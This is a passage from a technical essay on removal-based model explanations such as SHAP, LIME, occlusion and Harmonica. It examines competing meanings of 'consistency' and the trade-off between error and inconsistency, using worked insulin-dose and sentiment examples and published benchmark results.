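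Conversely, something in the input may not be a feature. For film reviews in the IMDb dataset, Zhang and colleagues treat each sentence as one feature, because masking several words in a sentence can make the whole paragraph hard to understand. If a review contains the word "awful", that word is part of the input but not one of its features, so an explanation that refers to it uses a concept from outside the feature list.

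"The review is sarcastic" refers to a property of the whole text, which isn't on the list of features. Unlike the absence of "very", this property can vary among the masks, because deleting a few words can remove the sarcasm. If someone labels every mask as sarcastic or not, sarcasm becomes a function of the masks. The explanation is universal in its wording, but it can be tested on the masks of one review.

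However, that test depends on the labels. Two readers who disagree about whether a shortened review is sarcastic will draw different predictions from the same explanation. Referring to the input's own words avoids this problem because anyone can check whether a word is there. Zhang and colleagues also allow an explanation to include a term for a group of features if people can understand the group. A phrase such as "not bad at all" can therefore have its own weight within the global setting.

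A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a prediction, can explain a model for a whole population. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Bastani and colleagues, who grow such a tree to imitate a more complicated model. Suppose a tree for diabetic patients has questions about age and blood sugar, which every record contains. The tree uses no outside concepts and gives the same function for every patient, but its scenarios are all the patients in the population rather than the masks of one record.

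Whether the tree uses only "the input's own features" depends on whether "feature" means a column or a value. Every patient has a blood sugar level, so the column is always part of the input. But for a patient with a level of 180, the branch for levels above 200 refers to values the patient does not have. A mask can keep the 180 or remove it, but it cannot describe the same patient with a level of 220.

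| Explanation | What it refers to | Scenarios it covers | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP weights, added up | The input's own features | All masks of one input | Global |
| "There is no 'very'" | A word outside the input | Sentences with and without "very" | Universal, unless "very: 0" is a feature |
| "The review is sarcastic" | A concept outside the feature list | Any text that a reader can judge, including masks | Universal by its wording |
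| Decision tree for a population | Columns that every record has | All records in the population | Neither, if "global" means the masks of one input |

Free text has the largest vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can count as the model's own explanation. They add that current language models are not always consistent or truthful. Such an explanation can refer to anything, but it often doesn't specify which other cases it is meant to cover.

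### Other meanings of "consistency"

Lundberg and Lee's consistency condition compares two models on one input. A feature's weight can fall from one model to the other only if its contribution to some combination of features also falls. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives an example of what the condition rules out. In a game with three players, player 1 adds 1 to the worth of any group. The groups that include player 1 are worth 1, 3, 5 and 8. Scoring each player by the average worth of the groups they belong to, as RISE does with features, gives player 1 a score of 4.25.

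Now player 2 adds 3 more to every group. Player 1 still adds 1, but the average worth of player 1's groups rises to 5.75. If player 2 then returns to the old level, player 1's score falls although player 1's contribution has not changed, which violates Lundberg and Lee's condition. The Shapley value gives player 1 a score of 1 throughout. SHAP therefore meets this condition, but its weights for A and B still change when the patient loses signal C.

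Covert and colleagues use "consistent" to describe how a method removes features. They say that replacing removed features with values that fit the remaining ones is consistent with the axioms of probability. Suppose half the patients with signals A and B also have C. If C is unknown for a patient with A and B, the output must be halfway between the average output for such patients with C and the average for those without it. This requirement relates the outputs for different masks to each other, but it doesn't guarantee that a linear function will match them. SHAP can use this kind of removal and still return different weights for different masks.

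In Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, consistency is a relation between scores for individual cases and scores for a whole dataset. They give the example of a loan model for which age is crucial overall but irrelevant to every individual borrower, which they would find confusing. Their local-global consistency therefore requires two averages to agree:

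- The value of any group of features over the dataset must be the average of its values in the individual cases.
- The importance of any feature over the dataset must be the average of its importance in the individual cases.

Harel and colleagues prove that these requirements conflict with the axioms behind Marginal Contribution Importance (MCI), which scores a feature by the most it adds to any group of other features. An invented example with two cases and two features shows why. In the first case, each feature alone has a value of 1, and so do both together. In the second, each feature alone has a value of 0, but both together have a value of 1. The most that either feature adds is 1 in each case, so its average importance is 1. But if we average the values first, each feature alone has a value of 0.5 and both together have a value of 1, so neither feature ever adds more than 0.5.

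The Shapley value avoids this conflict because it satisfies linearity, one of the axioms that Gevaert and Saeys use to define it. In the example, each feature gets 0.5 in both cases and 0.5 overall. The scores for individual cases can therefore agree perfectly with those for the dataset, although nobody has checked whether any of them still holds when a feature is removed.

Harel and colleagues also consider data-model consistency, which requires that if a model predicts the data perfectly, each feature has the same importance for the model as for the data. Their second theorem shows that the properties that define SHAP can satisfy this requirement only if every group of features has zero value in the data. The problem comes from duplicated information. If a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, a perfect model may use only one column. The columns then have different importance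 for the model, although they are equally important in the data.

Internal consistency, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which several measures of the same thing agree. It is often low for feature scores. Gevaert and Saeys cite studies in which different measures of explanation quality disagree about which method is best. They also cite work showing that methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict one another in practice, even when the axioms are supposed to allow only one method. For example, Kernel SHAP and the version of SHAP that draws replacement values to fit the remaining features both calculate Shapley values, but they remove features differently, so they can start from different outputs for the same mask.

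Sanjoy Dasgupta, Nave Frost and Michal Moshkovitz call an explanation method consistent to the extent that inputs with the same explanation receive the same prediction. This is almost the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues require. On the insulin table, SHAP is perfectly consistent in Dasgupta and colleagues' sense because its weights always add up to the dose, so two patients with the same weights have the same dose. A method that returns A + B + 2C for all eight masks is perfectly consistent in Zhang and colleagues' sense, but it fails Dasgupta and colleagues' test because it gives the same explanation for doses ranging from 0 to 4.

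Cynthia Rudin and Yaron Shaposhnik call a rule "globally consistent" if it holds for every case in a dataset to which it applies. For example, a lender might explain a decision by saying that the model rated every past applicant with a certain credit history as high risk. In the insulin table, the rule "patients with both A and C need 4 units" is globally consistent in this sense, because it is right for both masks that contain A and C. The rule is readable and never wrong, but it doesn't contradict the trinity theorem, because the theorem assumes that a surrogate gives an output in every scenario, and the rule gives none for the other six masks.

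Stability, which some authors call robustness, requires an explanation to change only a little when the input changes a little, such as when an image becomes slightly brighter. Removing a feature is often a much larger change, so a method can be stable under small brightness changes and still return very different weights once part of the image is gone.

In statistics, "universal consistency" has a long-established meaning unrelated to explanations. A learning rule is universally consistent if its expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grow, whatever distribution the data come from. "Universal" here refers to the range of possible distributions, whereas Zhang and colleagues use it to refer to concepts outside the input.

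## The argument that removal-based explanations reach only global consistency

Zhang and colleagues put removal-based explanations in the global setting, where an explanation can refer only to the input's own features. Explanations in this setting can still be inconsistent, as when SHAP's weights for the insulin patient change.

The paper doesn't argue for the claim. But most of an argument can be pieced together from its other sections and from the definitions in Covert and colleagues:

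1. A removal-based method takes one input and either keeps or removes each of its n features. Zhang and colleagues state this in their introduction.
2. The method therefore has at most 2ⁿ outputs of the model to work with. They state this too, and they insist that it describes these methods accurately and is not a simplification.
3. The explanation depends on those outputs alone. They leave this step unstated, but Covert and colleagues define a summary in a way that implies it. Their summary is a mathematical function that takes the outputs for all the masks and returns either a score for each feature or a set of selected features.
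4. The explanation can therefore refer only to the input's features and their combinations. Zhang and colleagues assert roughly this in their appendix, but they don't derive it from the earlier steps.

### Two models that agree on every mask

The argument is most convincing when two models differ only on inputs that masking never produces. The invented models P and Q below rate how positive a sentence is, from 0 to 1, based only on the words "happy" and "very".

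| Words in the sentence | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| No "happy" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Happy" without "very" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Happy" and "very" | 0.99 | 0.60 |

None of the eight masks of "I am happy" contains "very", so P and Q give the same output for all of them. For both models, SHAP, LIME and occlusion each give "happy" a weight of 0.30 and the other two words zero. Added to a starting value of 0.50, these weights give the models' exact output for every mask. The explanation is globally consistent, so the conflict in the impossible trinity theorem does not arise here. But adding "very" raises P's score by 0.19 and lowers Q's by 0.20, and neither change can be inferred from the explanation.

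Any summary of the same eight outputs, however clever, would predict the same score for "I am very happy" for both P and Q. Their real scores differ by 0.39, so the prediction would be wrong by at least 0.195 for one of them. If P scored the sentence 1 and Q scored it 0, the error would be at least 0.5 for one of them, which is no better than always guessing 0.5 without running the model.

Strictly, this doesn't prove step 4. A program could truthfully add the line "this sentence does not contain 'very'" to every explanation. But it would print the same line for P and Q, so it could not correctly report what difference the word makes to each model. The argument limits what an explanation can reveal about the model, and only indirectly limits which words it can use.

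Background knowledge can partly fill the gap. Someone who has used many sentiment models would guess that "very" raises the score, as it does in P. But that guess comes from experience with other models, and it would be wrong for Q. Even someone who knew that a model adds up a weight for each word could not infer the weight of a word that no mask contains.

The same reasoning applies to masks that a method doesn't use. Occlusion runs the insulin model on only the full record and the three records with one signal missing. A different model could give the same four doses but recommend nothing for patients with fewer than two signals, and occlusion would still return scores of 0, 0 and 1. No method can distinguish two models that agree on every input it uses. Removing features matters to the argument because it restricts which inputs a method uses.

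### Replacements bring in outside content

In the example, removing a word left nothing in its place. Many methods instead replace the word, often with something from outside the input.

Suppose a language model fills the gap left by a removed word with one or more words. When "am" is missing from "I am happy", it inserts "am" half the time and "am very" the other half. The output for this mask is the average of the scores for "I am happy" and "I am very happy". The average is 0.895 for P and 0.70 for Q, so the two models no longer agree on every mask.

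Occlusion now gives "am" a weight of 0.80 − 0.895 = −0.095 for P and 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 for Q. The explanations differ because the models treat "very" differently, but the difference appears in the weight for "am", which both models ignore. A reader who knew the two fillers and their proportions could work back from 0.895 to P's score of 0.99. With hundreds of possible fillers, the reader could not recover the score for any of them from one average.

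Averaging a model's outputs can hide how the model behaves. Suppose a patient has a blood sugar level of 180, and a method removes this value by substituting the levels of three other patients, 100, 180 and 260, and averaging the results. One model recommends 2, 4 and 6 units at these levels, and another recommends 6, 4 and 2. Both recommend 4 units for the patient and average 4 units when the value is removed, so occlusion gives blood sugar a score of 0 for both models. The method runs both models at 260, where their recommendations differ by 4 units, but averaging discards this difference.

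Outside data can also give weight to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose half of all patients have both A and C, the others have neither, and a model gives 2 units for C and ignores A. The table compares two ways of replacing removed signals for a patient who has both.

| Signals kept | Replacements that fit the remaining signals | Replacements from any patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
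| A | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP's weights | A 0.5, C 0.5 | A 0, C 1 |

When the replacement values fit the features that are kept, keeping A implies that C is present too, so A gets half the credit. Covert and colleagues recognise this effect. They recommend such replacements for finding hidden influences, such as bias from a sensitive attribute, and for discovering relationships in the real world. They say other replacements may be better for users who care about how the model calculates its output.

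They also tested how much the replacements matter in practice. They trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then explained its predictions for 256 people using 30 methods, which combined six ways of removing features with five ways of summarizing their effects. Replacing features with default values, or with values drawn uniformly from each feature's range, produced very different explanations from the other four ways of removing features. The model and the people were the same throughout, so those differences came from the values that replaced the missing features.

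Outside content is not necessarily a flaw. Covert and colleagues compare this kind of removal to Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory in psychology, which holds that people judge what is normal by recalling or imagining similar cases in which some facts stay fixed and others vary. On this view, asking what a patient's blood sugar contributed to the dose already involves other patients, because it means asking how the dose differs from what would be normal without that information.

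### More than the mask outputs

Six feature-selection methods on Covert and colleagues' list can use more than 2ⁿ outputs. They look for a small set of important features, which is a choice among 2ⁿ masks of 0s and 1s, but to speed up the search they let each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1. An image method might blur a patch only partly, for example. This weakens the argument only slightly, because a partly blurred image still contains only the original image and the blur.

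Step 3 has more serious exceptions. LossSHAP and CXPlain explain the model's error, so they need the correct answer as well as the model's outputs. A word that raises a review's score counts as helpful if the review is positive, because it reduces the error, and as harmful if the review is negative. Two people who labelled the same review differently could therefore get opposite explanations from identical mask outputs.

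CXPlain and four of the feature-selection methods also train a second model that produces explanations directly. This explainer trains on many inputs, perhaps including "I am very happy", which can affect its explanation of "I am happy". So it could return different scores for P and Q even though the two models agree on every mask. It would still score only the words "I", "am" and "happy", so a reader could not trace the difference to "very".

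### Methods that cover a whole dataset

Step 1 is false for methods that explain a model's behaviour across a dataset, such as permutation tests. Another is SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020. It divides the model's accuracy among the columns of the dataset using Shapley values. For a set S of columns, SAGE uses

$$v(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(F(X_S),\,Y\bigr)\bigr],$$

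where F(X_S) is the model's output when it has only the columns in S, Y is the correct answer, and ℓ measures the error. The average runs over the whole dataset. With n columns there are still 2ⁿ values of v, but each one combines many inputs.

Suppose a dataset has two sentences, "I am happy" with a correct rating of 0.80 and "I am very happy" with a correct rating of 0.99, and each word has its own column. P rates both correctly. In a permutation test, shuffling the column for "very" gives each sentence the wrong value half the time. P's rating is then off by 0.19, so its average error rises from 0 to 0.095. Q's average error is 0.195 both before and after the shuffle. If SAGE also measures the size of the error, it gives "very" the same importances, 0.095 for P and 0 for Q.

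Both methods can therefore distinguish P from Q. But Q's score of 0 is easy to misread, because "very" changes Q's output by 0.20. The score is 0 because "very" raises the error on one sentence by as much as it lowers it on the other. These methods measure how much a word reduces the model's error, which may reveal little about how the model uses the word. They also give one number for the whole dataset, so even P's score of 0.095 doesn't show what would happen if "very" were added to "I am happy".

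Covert and colleagues note that a SAGE explanation is the average of the LossSHAP explanations for all inputs in the dataset. Each LossSHAP explanation fixes one input, as step 1 requires. SAGE can cover "very" because some inputs in the dataset contain the word, and it can be removed from those inputs like any other feature.

### What can count as a feature

A single-input method can also go further than the argument suggests if it uses a different list of features. In their ImageNet experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided each 224 by 224 pixel image into 16 super-pixels, which reduced 50,176 pixels to 16 removable pieces with 65,536 possible masks. For some other images, they used object outlines from the MS-COCO dataset, so one removable piece could be a whole dog. An explanation could then refer to "the dog", although that concept came from the dataset's annotators and not from the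 pixels.

The choice of features can make an absent word removable, as with the dictionary feature "very: 0". Suppose a method removes this feature from "I am happy" by substituting values from other sentences, half of which contain "very". The output becomes 0.895 for P and 0.70 for Q, so occlusion gives "very: 0" a score of −0.095 for P and 0.10 for Q. The gap-filling example produced the same scores but assigned them to the wrong word.

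For P, the result means that the absence of "very" lowers the score. This is nearly the same as the explanation Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate the universal setting, but an ordinary removal-based method produced it. By their wording it might still count as global, because "very: 0" is one of the input's features. The method can only produce such explanations for words in the dictionary, and only if some of the replacement values include them.

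Another way to introduce "very" is to start from the longer sentence, "I am very happy". SHAP then gives "happy" 0.395 and "very" 0.095 for P, but 0.20 and −0.10 for Q. However, someone has to think of "very" first, because no masked version of "I am happy" contains it.

ConceptSHAP goes further by removing concepts. Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and it works roughly as follows:

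1. It represents a concept, such as stripes, as a direction in the activations of one of the network's hidden layers.
2. It scores each input by how strongly the activations point in each concept's direction.
3. It trains a small function to reconstruct the layer's activations from the concept scores, and measures how much of the network's accuracy survives.
4. It repeats this with some of the concepts left out and divides the surviving accuracy among the concepts by their Shapley values.

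ConceptSHAP assigns importance to concepts such as stripes, so a removal-based explanation can refer to something other than the input's raw features. This fits Covert and colleagues' remark that removal can explain any function that accommodates missing inputs. But ConceptSHAP, like SAGE, explains accuracy over a whole dataset, which it divides among concepts. It can show that a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras without predicting how adding stripes to a particular photograph of a horse would change the network's output.

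In each of these cases, someone has to make the word or concept removable before the method can measure its effect. Removal-based methods consider what would have happened without something, which psychologists call subtractive counterfactual reasoning, as Covert and colleagues point out. "The sentence doesn't contain 'very'" instead concerns what would happen if something were added.

### Explanations that refer only to the input without removing anything

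Even if every removal-based explanation belonged to the global setting, not every explanation in the global setting would have to be removal-based. Zhang and colleagues obscure this by writing that the global setting "falls under the category" of removal-based explanations. Read literally, this means that any explanation limited to the input's features must come from removing some of them. Gradient methods are a counterexample, and the paper's survey of related work lists them separately.

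A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. Calculating gradients for the insulin model requires letting each signal have any strength from 0 to 1 in the formula for the doses, A + B + 2C + AB + AC + BC − 3ABC. The gradient for A is 1 + B + C − 3BC, which is 0 when all three signals are at full strength. The gradients for B and C at that point are 0 and 1. These match occlusion's scores, although calculating them doesn't involve removing any signals.

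Integrated gradients, a method by Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

If the baseline is a patient with no signals, all three signals have strength t along the line. The gradient for A is then 1 + 2t − 3t², which averages 1, so A gets 1. B also gets 1 and C gets 2, the same values SHAP gives. The game theorist Guillermo Owen proved in 1972 that the two methods always agree for formulas with no squares or higher powers.

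For other formulas, integrated gradients can differ from SHAP even when every mask output is unchanged. Adding the term 6A(1 − A)B to the formula changes none of the eight doses, because A(1 − A) is 0 whenever A is 0 or 1. SHAP's weights stay at 1, 1 and 2, but the integrated gradients become 0, 2 and 2. They still add up to the dose and refer only to the input's own features, A, B and C, even though the masks do not determine them. Steps 1 to 3 are therefore not necessary for the conclusion in step 4.

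In a model that uses dictionary features, gradients can also be calculated for words that a sentence doesn't contain, such as "very" in "I am happy". If the formulas for P and Q contain no squares or higher powers, these gradients are 0.19 and −0.20, exactly the effects of adding the word. A real network's output may curve as the word's feature goes from 0 to 1, so its gradient would only roughly indicate the effect of adding the word.

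### The claim that survives

The argument holds for a method that meets three conditions. The method explains one input, divided into a fixed list of pieces. It removes a piece by deleting it or by covering it with a fixed filler, such as grey, or with something made from the input. It calculates the explanation only from the model's outputs on the resulting inputs. Such a method cannot reveal how the model responds to anything that never appears in those inputs, because another model could give the same outputs on all of them but respond differently to what they leave out.

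Far fewer methods meet these conditions than the 26 that Zhang and colleagues place in the global setting. The paper that first presented the removal framework, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), has a table with 29 entries, because it counts some variants separately. They can be sorted like this:

| Type of method | Entries | Does the argument apply? |
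|---|---|---|
| Covers a whole dataset, such as SAGE | 8 | No, because the input is not fixed |
| Covers one input and uses other feature values or models trained on partial inputs, such as Kernel SHAP | 13 | Only in a weaker form |
| Covers one input and uses only that input and a fixed filler, but trains an explainer on other inputs (CXPlain and MM) | 2 | Only in a weaker form |
| Covers one input and uses only that input and a fixed filler, such as occlusion | 6 | Yes |

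The last six methods are for images. LIME for text isn't listed separately, but it also qualifies when it deletes words.

In the weaker form, content from outside the input can change the weights, but the method still assigns every effect to a piece on its list. If "very" is not on the list, the method may attribute the word's effect to "am" or average it out. If the list includes "very: 0" and some of the replacements contain the word, the method can report the word's effect directly.

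## How close removal-based methods come to global consistency

A removal-based method can be consistent if it returns the same surrogate for every mask, but the impossible trinity theorem implies that it will then have some error. The size of that error can only be found by measuring it on real models. To do this, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method called Harmonica and compared it with SHAP, LIME and others on text and images.

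### One surrogate for every mask

Elad Hazan, Adam Klivans and Yang Yuan designed Harmonica to tune the settings of learning algorithms. Yuan is also an author of the paper on consistency, which uses it for explanations. It has four steps:

1. Choose a collection 𝒞 of Fourier terms that the surrogate may use, usually all terms for sets of at most two or three features.
2. Draw T masks at random, all equally likely, and run the model on each.
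3. Find the coefficients α that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\sum_{S\in\mathcal{C}}\alpha_S\,\chi_S(x_t)-f(x_t)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{S\in\mathcal{C}}|\alpha_S|.$$

4. Return the sum of the terms α_S χ_S as the explanation for every mask.

The first part of the formula measures the error on the sampled masks. The second part penalizes large coefficients with weight λ, which pushes small ones to exactly zero and so shortens the explanation. Statisticians call this kind of regression the lasso.

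Suppose Harmonica uses all eight insulin masks once and allows terms for single signals and pairs. With λ = 0, it returns the model's Fourier coefficients except the one for the triple term. With λ = 2, every coefficient moves 0.125 closer to zero. The pair coefficients were −0.125, so they become zero, and the surrogate becomes 0.25 + A + B + 2C. This surrogate is easier to read, but the root-mean-square error rises from 0.375 to 0.5, and the surrogate is no longer truthful because its remaining coefficients differ from the model's.

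LIME also fits a sparse regression, but it gives more weight to masks near the original input. Harmonica counts as consistent because its calculation doesn't depend on which mask the user is asking about. But this consistency is lost if the doctor runs Harmonica again on the patient with only A and B. That patient's record has just four masks, with doses of 0, 1, 1 and 3. The best linear fit is −0.25 + 1.5A + 1.5B, whereas the linear fit for the full record gave A and B 1.25 each. To stay consistent, the doctor must use the first surrogate for all the what-if questions. Using SHAP's first surrogate in the same way would be equally consistent, but with a different error.

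### When a random sample of masks is enough

Harmonica comes with a guarantee. Suppose the terms outside 𝒞 add at most ε/4 to the average of f², and the absolute values of all the model's coefficients add up to at most s. Then Harmonica finds a surrogate with a mean squared error of at most ε from

$$T=\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{s^2}{\varepsilon}\,\log|\mathcal{C}|\right)$$

masks, where the symbol Õ leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. (The theorem speaks of the interpretation error, but its proof bounds the square of it.) The proof gives a success rate of at least one half, and more masks can raise it.

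The guarantee is useful for longer inputs because the number of masks it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of Fourier terms. A review of 20 words has over a million masks, but only 211 Fourier terms with at most two words and 1,351 with at most three. Going from pairs to triples multiplies the number of terms by about six but the required masks by only about 1.35. The guarantee doesn't help with the insulin table, because s²/ε alone is above 50 and there are only eight masks.

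Zhang and colleagues also consider a simpler method, Low-degree, which estimates each coefficient separately by averaging f(x)χ_S(x) over the sampled masks. They say that it needs on the order of 1/ε² masks, while Harmonica needs on the order of 1/ε. However, ε is the error of a single coefficient in the first bound and the total squared error in the second. For the same total squared error, both bounds grow like 1/ε, but Low-degree's also grows with the number of terms, while Harmonica's grows with the logarithm of that number. In their test on film reviews, Low-degree with 10,000 masks was less accurate than Harmonica with 2,000.

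The guarantee assumes that the permitted terms capture most of the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues call this a weak assumption, because no existing method could give a consistent and meaningful explanation of a model that violates it. That may be a good reason not to prefer another method, but it doesn't make Harmonica's surrogate accurate. Even a model with a very short Fourier expansion can violate the assumption. If the output depends only on whether an even number of ten particular words are missing, the expansion needs just one term besides the constant. That term involves all ten words, so a version of Harmonica limited to terms of at most three words would miss it.

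### Allowing more than one surrogate

Harmonica-local draws only masks close to the original input, and is more accurate there and less accurate farther away. Harmonica-anchor extends this idea to the other masks. It picks k random masks as anchors, assigns every sampled mask to the nearest anchor, and fits a separate surrogate to each group. The distance between two masks can be the number of features on which they differ.

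For the insulin patient, the two anchors are the empty record and the full record. Masks with at most one signal are assigned to the empty record and use the surrogate A + B + 2C, while masks with at least two are assigned to the full record and use 3 + C. If λ is 0, these surrogates give the right dose in all eight scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues score the inconsistency of a set of k surrogates as log k. With logarithms to base 2, Harmonica scores 0 because it uses a single surrogate, and a pair of surrogates scores 1. A method with a different surrogate for each of the 2^n masks scores n, and they place attribution methods such as SHAP close to that value.

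Counting surrogates ignores how different they are. Another exact pair for the insulin table also scores 1. It uses weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 for patients with exactly two signals and 1, 1 and 2 for everyone else. The weight of A rises from 1 to 1.5 in this pair but falls from 1 to 0 in the anchor pair, where the doctor would be told first that A matters and then that it doesn't.

The spectrum distance captures this difference. In its usual form, it is the square root of the summed squared differences between two surrogates' Fourier coefficients. By Parseval's identity, it equals the root-mean-square difference between their predictions over all masks, which is 1.73 units for the anchor pair and 0.87 for the other. A further variant, Harmonica-anchor-constrained, penalises surrogates whose coefficients differ from the average of all k, and a second weight, λ₂, sets the strength of this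 penalty.

### The trade-off theorem

Theorem 4 of the paper relates error to inconsistency when several surrogates share the masks. Divide the masks into regions 𝒳₁, …, 𝒳_N and give each region its own surrogate g_i. Let ḡ be the average of the surrogates, and let the error on a region be

$$\lVert h\rVert_{\mathcal{X}_i}=\Bigl(2^{-n}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}_i}h(x)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

The total error and the total inconsistency are

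$$\mathbb{I}_{\text{total}}=\sum_i\lVert f-g_i\rVert_{\mathcal{X}_i},\qquad \mathbb{D}_{\text{total}}=\sum_i\lVert g_i-\bar g\rVert_{\mathcal{X}_i}.$$

The first part of the theorem is

$$\mathbb{I}_{\text{total}}+\mathbb{D}_{\text{total}}\;\ge\;\sum_i\lVert f-\bar g\rVert_{\mathcal{X}_i}.$$

By the triangle inequality, the distance from f to ḡ in each region is at most the distance from f to g_i plus the distance from g_i to ḡ.

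The second part brings in g†, the single simple function with the smallest error over all masks, and claims that

$$\sum_i\lVert f-\bar g\rVert_{\mathcal{X}_i}\;\ge\;\sum_i\lVert f-g^\dagger\rVert_{\mathcal{X}_i}\;=\;\mathbb{I}_2(f,g^\dagger).$$

The paper's appendix proves only the first part, and the second is wrong as printed. The insulin table gives a counterexample to the equality. If one region contains the three patients with exactly two signals and the other contains everyone else, the best linear surrogate, 1.25A + 1.25B + 2.25C, has an error of 0.31 on each region. These errors add up to 0.61, but the surrogate's error over all masks is 0.43. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared regional errors, so the sum over regions is usually larger than the total and never smaller. The inequality before the equality doesn't follow either, because g† minimises the total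 error, not the sum over regions.

The conclusion can still be saved by a different route:

$$\sum_i\lVert f-\bar g\rVert_{\mathcal{X}_i}\;\ge\;\lVert f-\bar g\rVert\;\ge\;\lVert f-g^\dagger\rVert=\mathbb{I}_2(f,g^\dagger).$$

The last inequality requires ḡ to be a simple function, since g† is the best only among simple functions. ḡ is simple if "simple" means linear, or built from a fixed collection of terms. It may not be if "simple" means using at most K features, as in LIME, because the average of two such functions with different features may use 2K features.

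The error and the inconsistency together can never fall below the error of the best single surrogate, which is 0.43 on the insulin table. Both exact pairs have no error, so each must have a total inconsistency of at least 0.43. The pair with weights of 1, 1, 2 and 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 has 0.61, and the anchor pair has 1.12. The theorem gives no such limit for log k, the measure based on the number of surrogates.

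### Methods that score groups of features

Some of Harmonica's competitors in the experiments also give weights to pairs. Faith-Shap, by Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar, extends the regression behind Kernel SHAP. It finds the best surrogate with terms for groups up to a chosen size, weighting the masks as Kernel SHAP does and requiring the surrogate to match the model on the full and empty inputs. For the insulin patient with pairs allowed, it gives 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B, 2.5 for C and −0.5 for each pair. The predicted dose is right for the full and empty records and off by half a unit in the other six scenarios. Harmonica with pairs and no penalty is off by only 0.375 in those six, but it is also wrong for the actual patient, predicting 4.375 units.

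In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) describe a related method, Faith-Banzhaf, that weights all masks equally. They show that its surrogate is the model's Fourier expansion cut off at the chosen group size. Harmonica therefore estimates the same function as Faith-Banzhaf, apart from the effect of the penalty.

The Shapley-Taylor index scores groups of features by another rule, and Integrated Hessians scores pairs using second derivatives, much as integrated gradients uses first derivatives. Zhang and colleagues tried most of these methods by hand on small polynomials with three features. They report that, when triples are allowed, Harmonica, Low-degree and Faith-Shap reproduce a third-order polynomial but Shapley-Taylor does not. Harmonica's success is unsurprising, because every function of three masked features is such a polynomial. The Shapley-Taylor result looks like a mistake,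 because under the formula in Kang and colleagues, its scores for groups of up to three out of three features also reproduce any function.

### Results on text and images

Zhang and colleagues ran the main comparison on three datasets. The features are words in SST-2 (short excerpts from film reviews), sentences in IMDb, and 16 super-pixels in ImageNet. A convolutional network with a test accuracy of 85.6% classified the text, and the standard network ResNet-101 classified 1,000 random images. Each method explained the original input, and its surrogate then predicted the model's output on masks with at most r features removed. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for r = 1 and for all masks.

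| Method | SST-2, r = 1 | SST-2, all | IMDb, r = 1 | IMDb, all | ImageNet, r = 1 | ImageNet, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonica, up to pairs | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.023 | 0.052 | 0.129 | 0.169 |
| Harmonica, up to triples | 0.043 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.105 | 0.157 |
| LIME | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.242 | 0.326 |
| SHAP | 0.079 | 0.214 | 0.085 | 0.167 | 0.120 | 0.312 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.113 | 0.287 | 0.123 | 0.207 | 0.232 | 0.511 |
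| Integrated Hessians | 0.087 | 0.271 | 0.118 | 0.232 | 1.368 | 3.214 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.227 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 0.060 | 0.162 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.210 |

Harmonica has the lowest errors on both text datasets. The network's output on these datasets lies between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.05 on IMDb is fairly small. On ImageNet with at most one super-pixel removed, SHAP and Faith-Shap both beat Harmonica with pairs. With triples, Harmonica is ahead on this measure, but SHAP still has a slightly lower mean absolute error, and its error is 0.1 or more on 29% of the masks, against 32% for Harmonica. SHAP also beats Harmonica with triples at r = 1 when the network is ResNet-18 (0.103 against 0.125) or VGG16 (0.104 against 0.129), and when a blur replaces the missing super-pixels (0.018 against 0.020).

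Harmonica's sampling probably explains this. An image with 16 pieces has 65,536 masks, and only 17 of them remove at most one piece, so a random sample of 2,000 has about a 40% chance of containing any of those 17. SHAP is exact on the original image and gives extra weight to the masks that remove one piece.

Occlusion isn't in the comparison, but it would beat them all at r = 1, because it needs only those 17 masks and predicts each without error.

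When the score covers all masks equally, Harmonica has the opposite advantage, because it fits its surrogate to the same distribution of masks that the test uses. No surrogate with the same terms can have a lower root-mean-square error than the model's own Fourier expansion restricted to those terms. A good enough approximation of that expansion must therefore beat Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor with pairs, as well as LIME and SHAP, so the experiment only shows by how much. On ImageNet, Harmonica with pairs has an error of 0.169, compared with 0.210 for Faith-Shap, which is a modest gain given that the test favours Harmonica.

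Harmonica's margins over LIME and SHAP are larger, but partly because its explanations are longer. For 16 super-pixels, a linear surrogate has 17 adjustable numbers, while Harmonica may use 137 with pairs and 697 with triples. The table doesn't include a version of Harmonica limited to single features, so readers can't use it to separate the benefit of extra terms from the benefit of a better fit.

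The reported running times are also hard to compare. On SST-2, Harmonica with pairs took 225 seconds, SHAP 1,235 and LIME 1,499, but Harmonica ran its masks in parallel and the other two ran theirs one after another.

These figures measure how wrong a user who kept the first explanation would be. They don't measure inconsistency in the doctor's sense, because the experiments didn't rerun SHAP on shortened inputs to see how much its weights changed.

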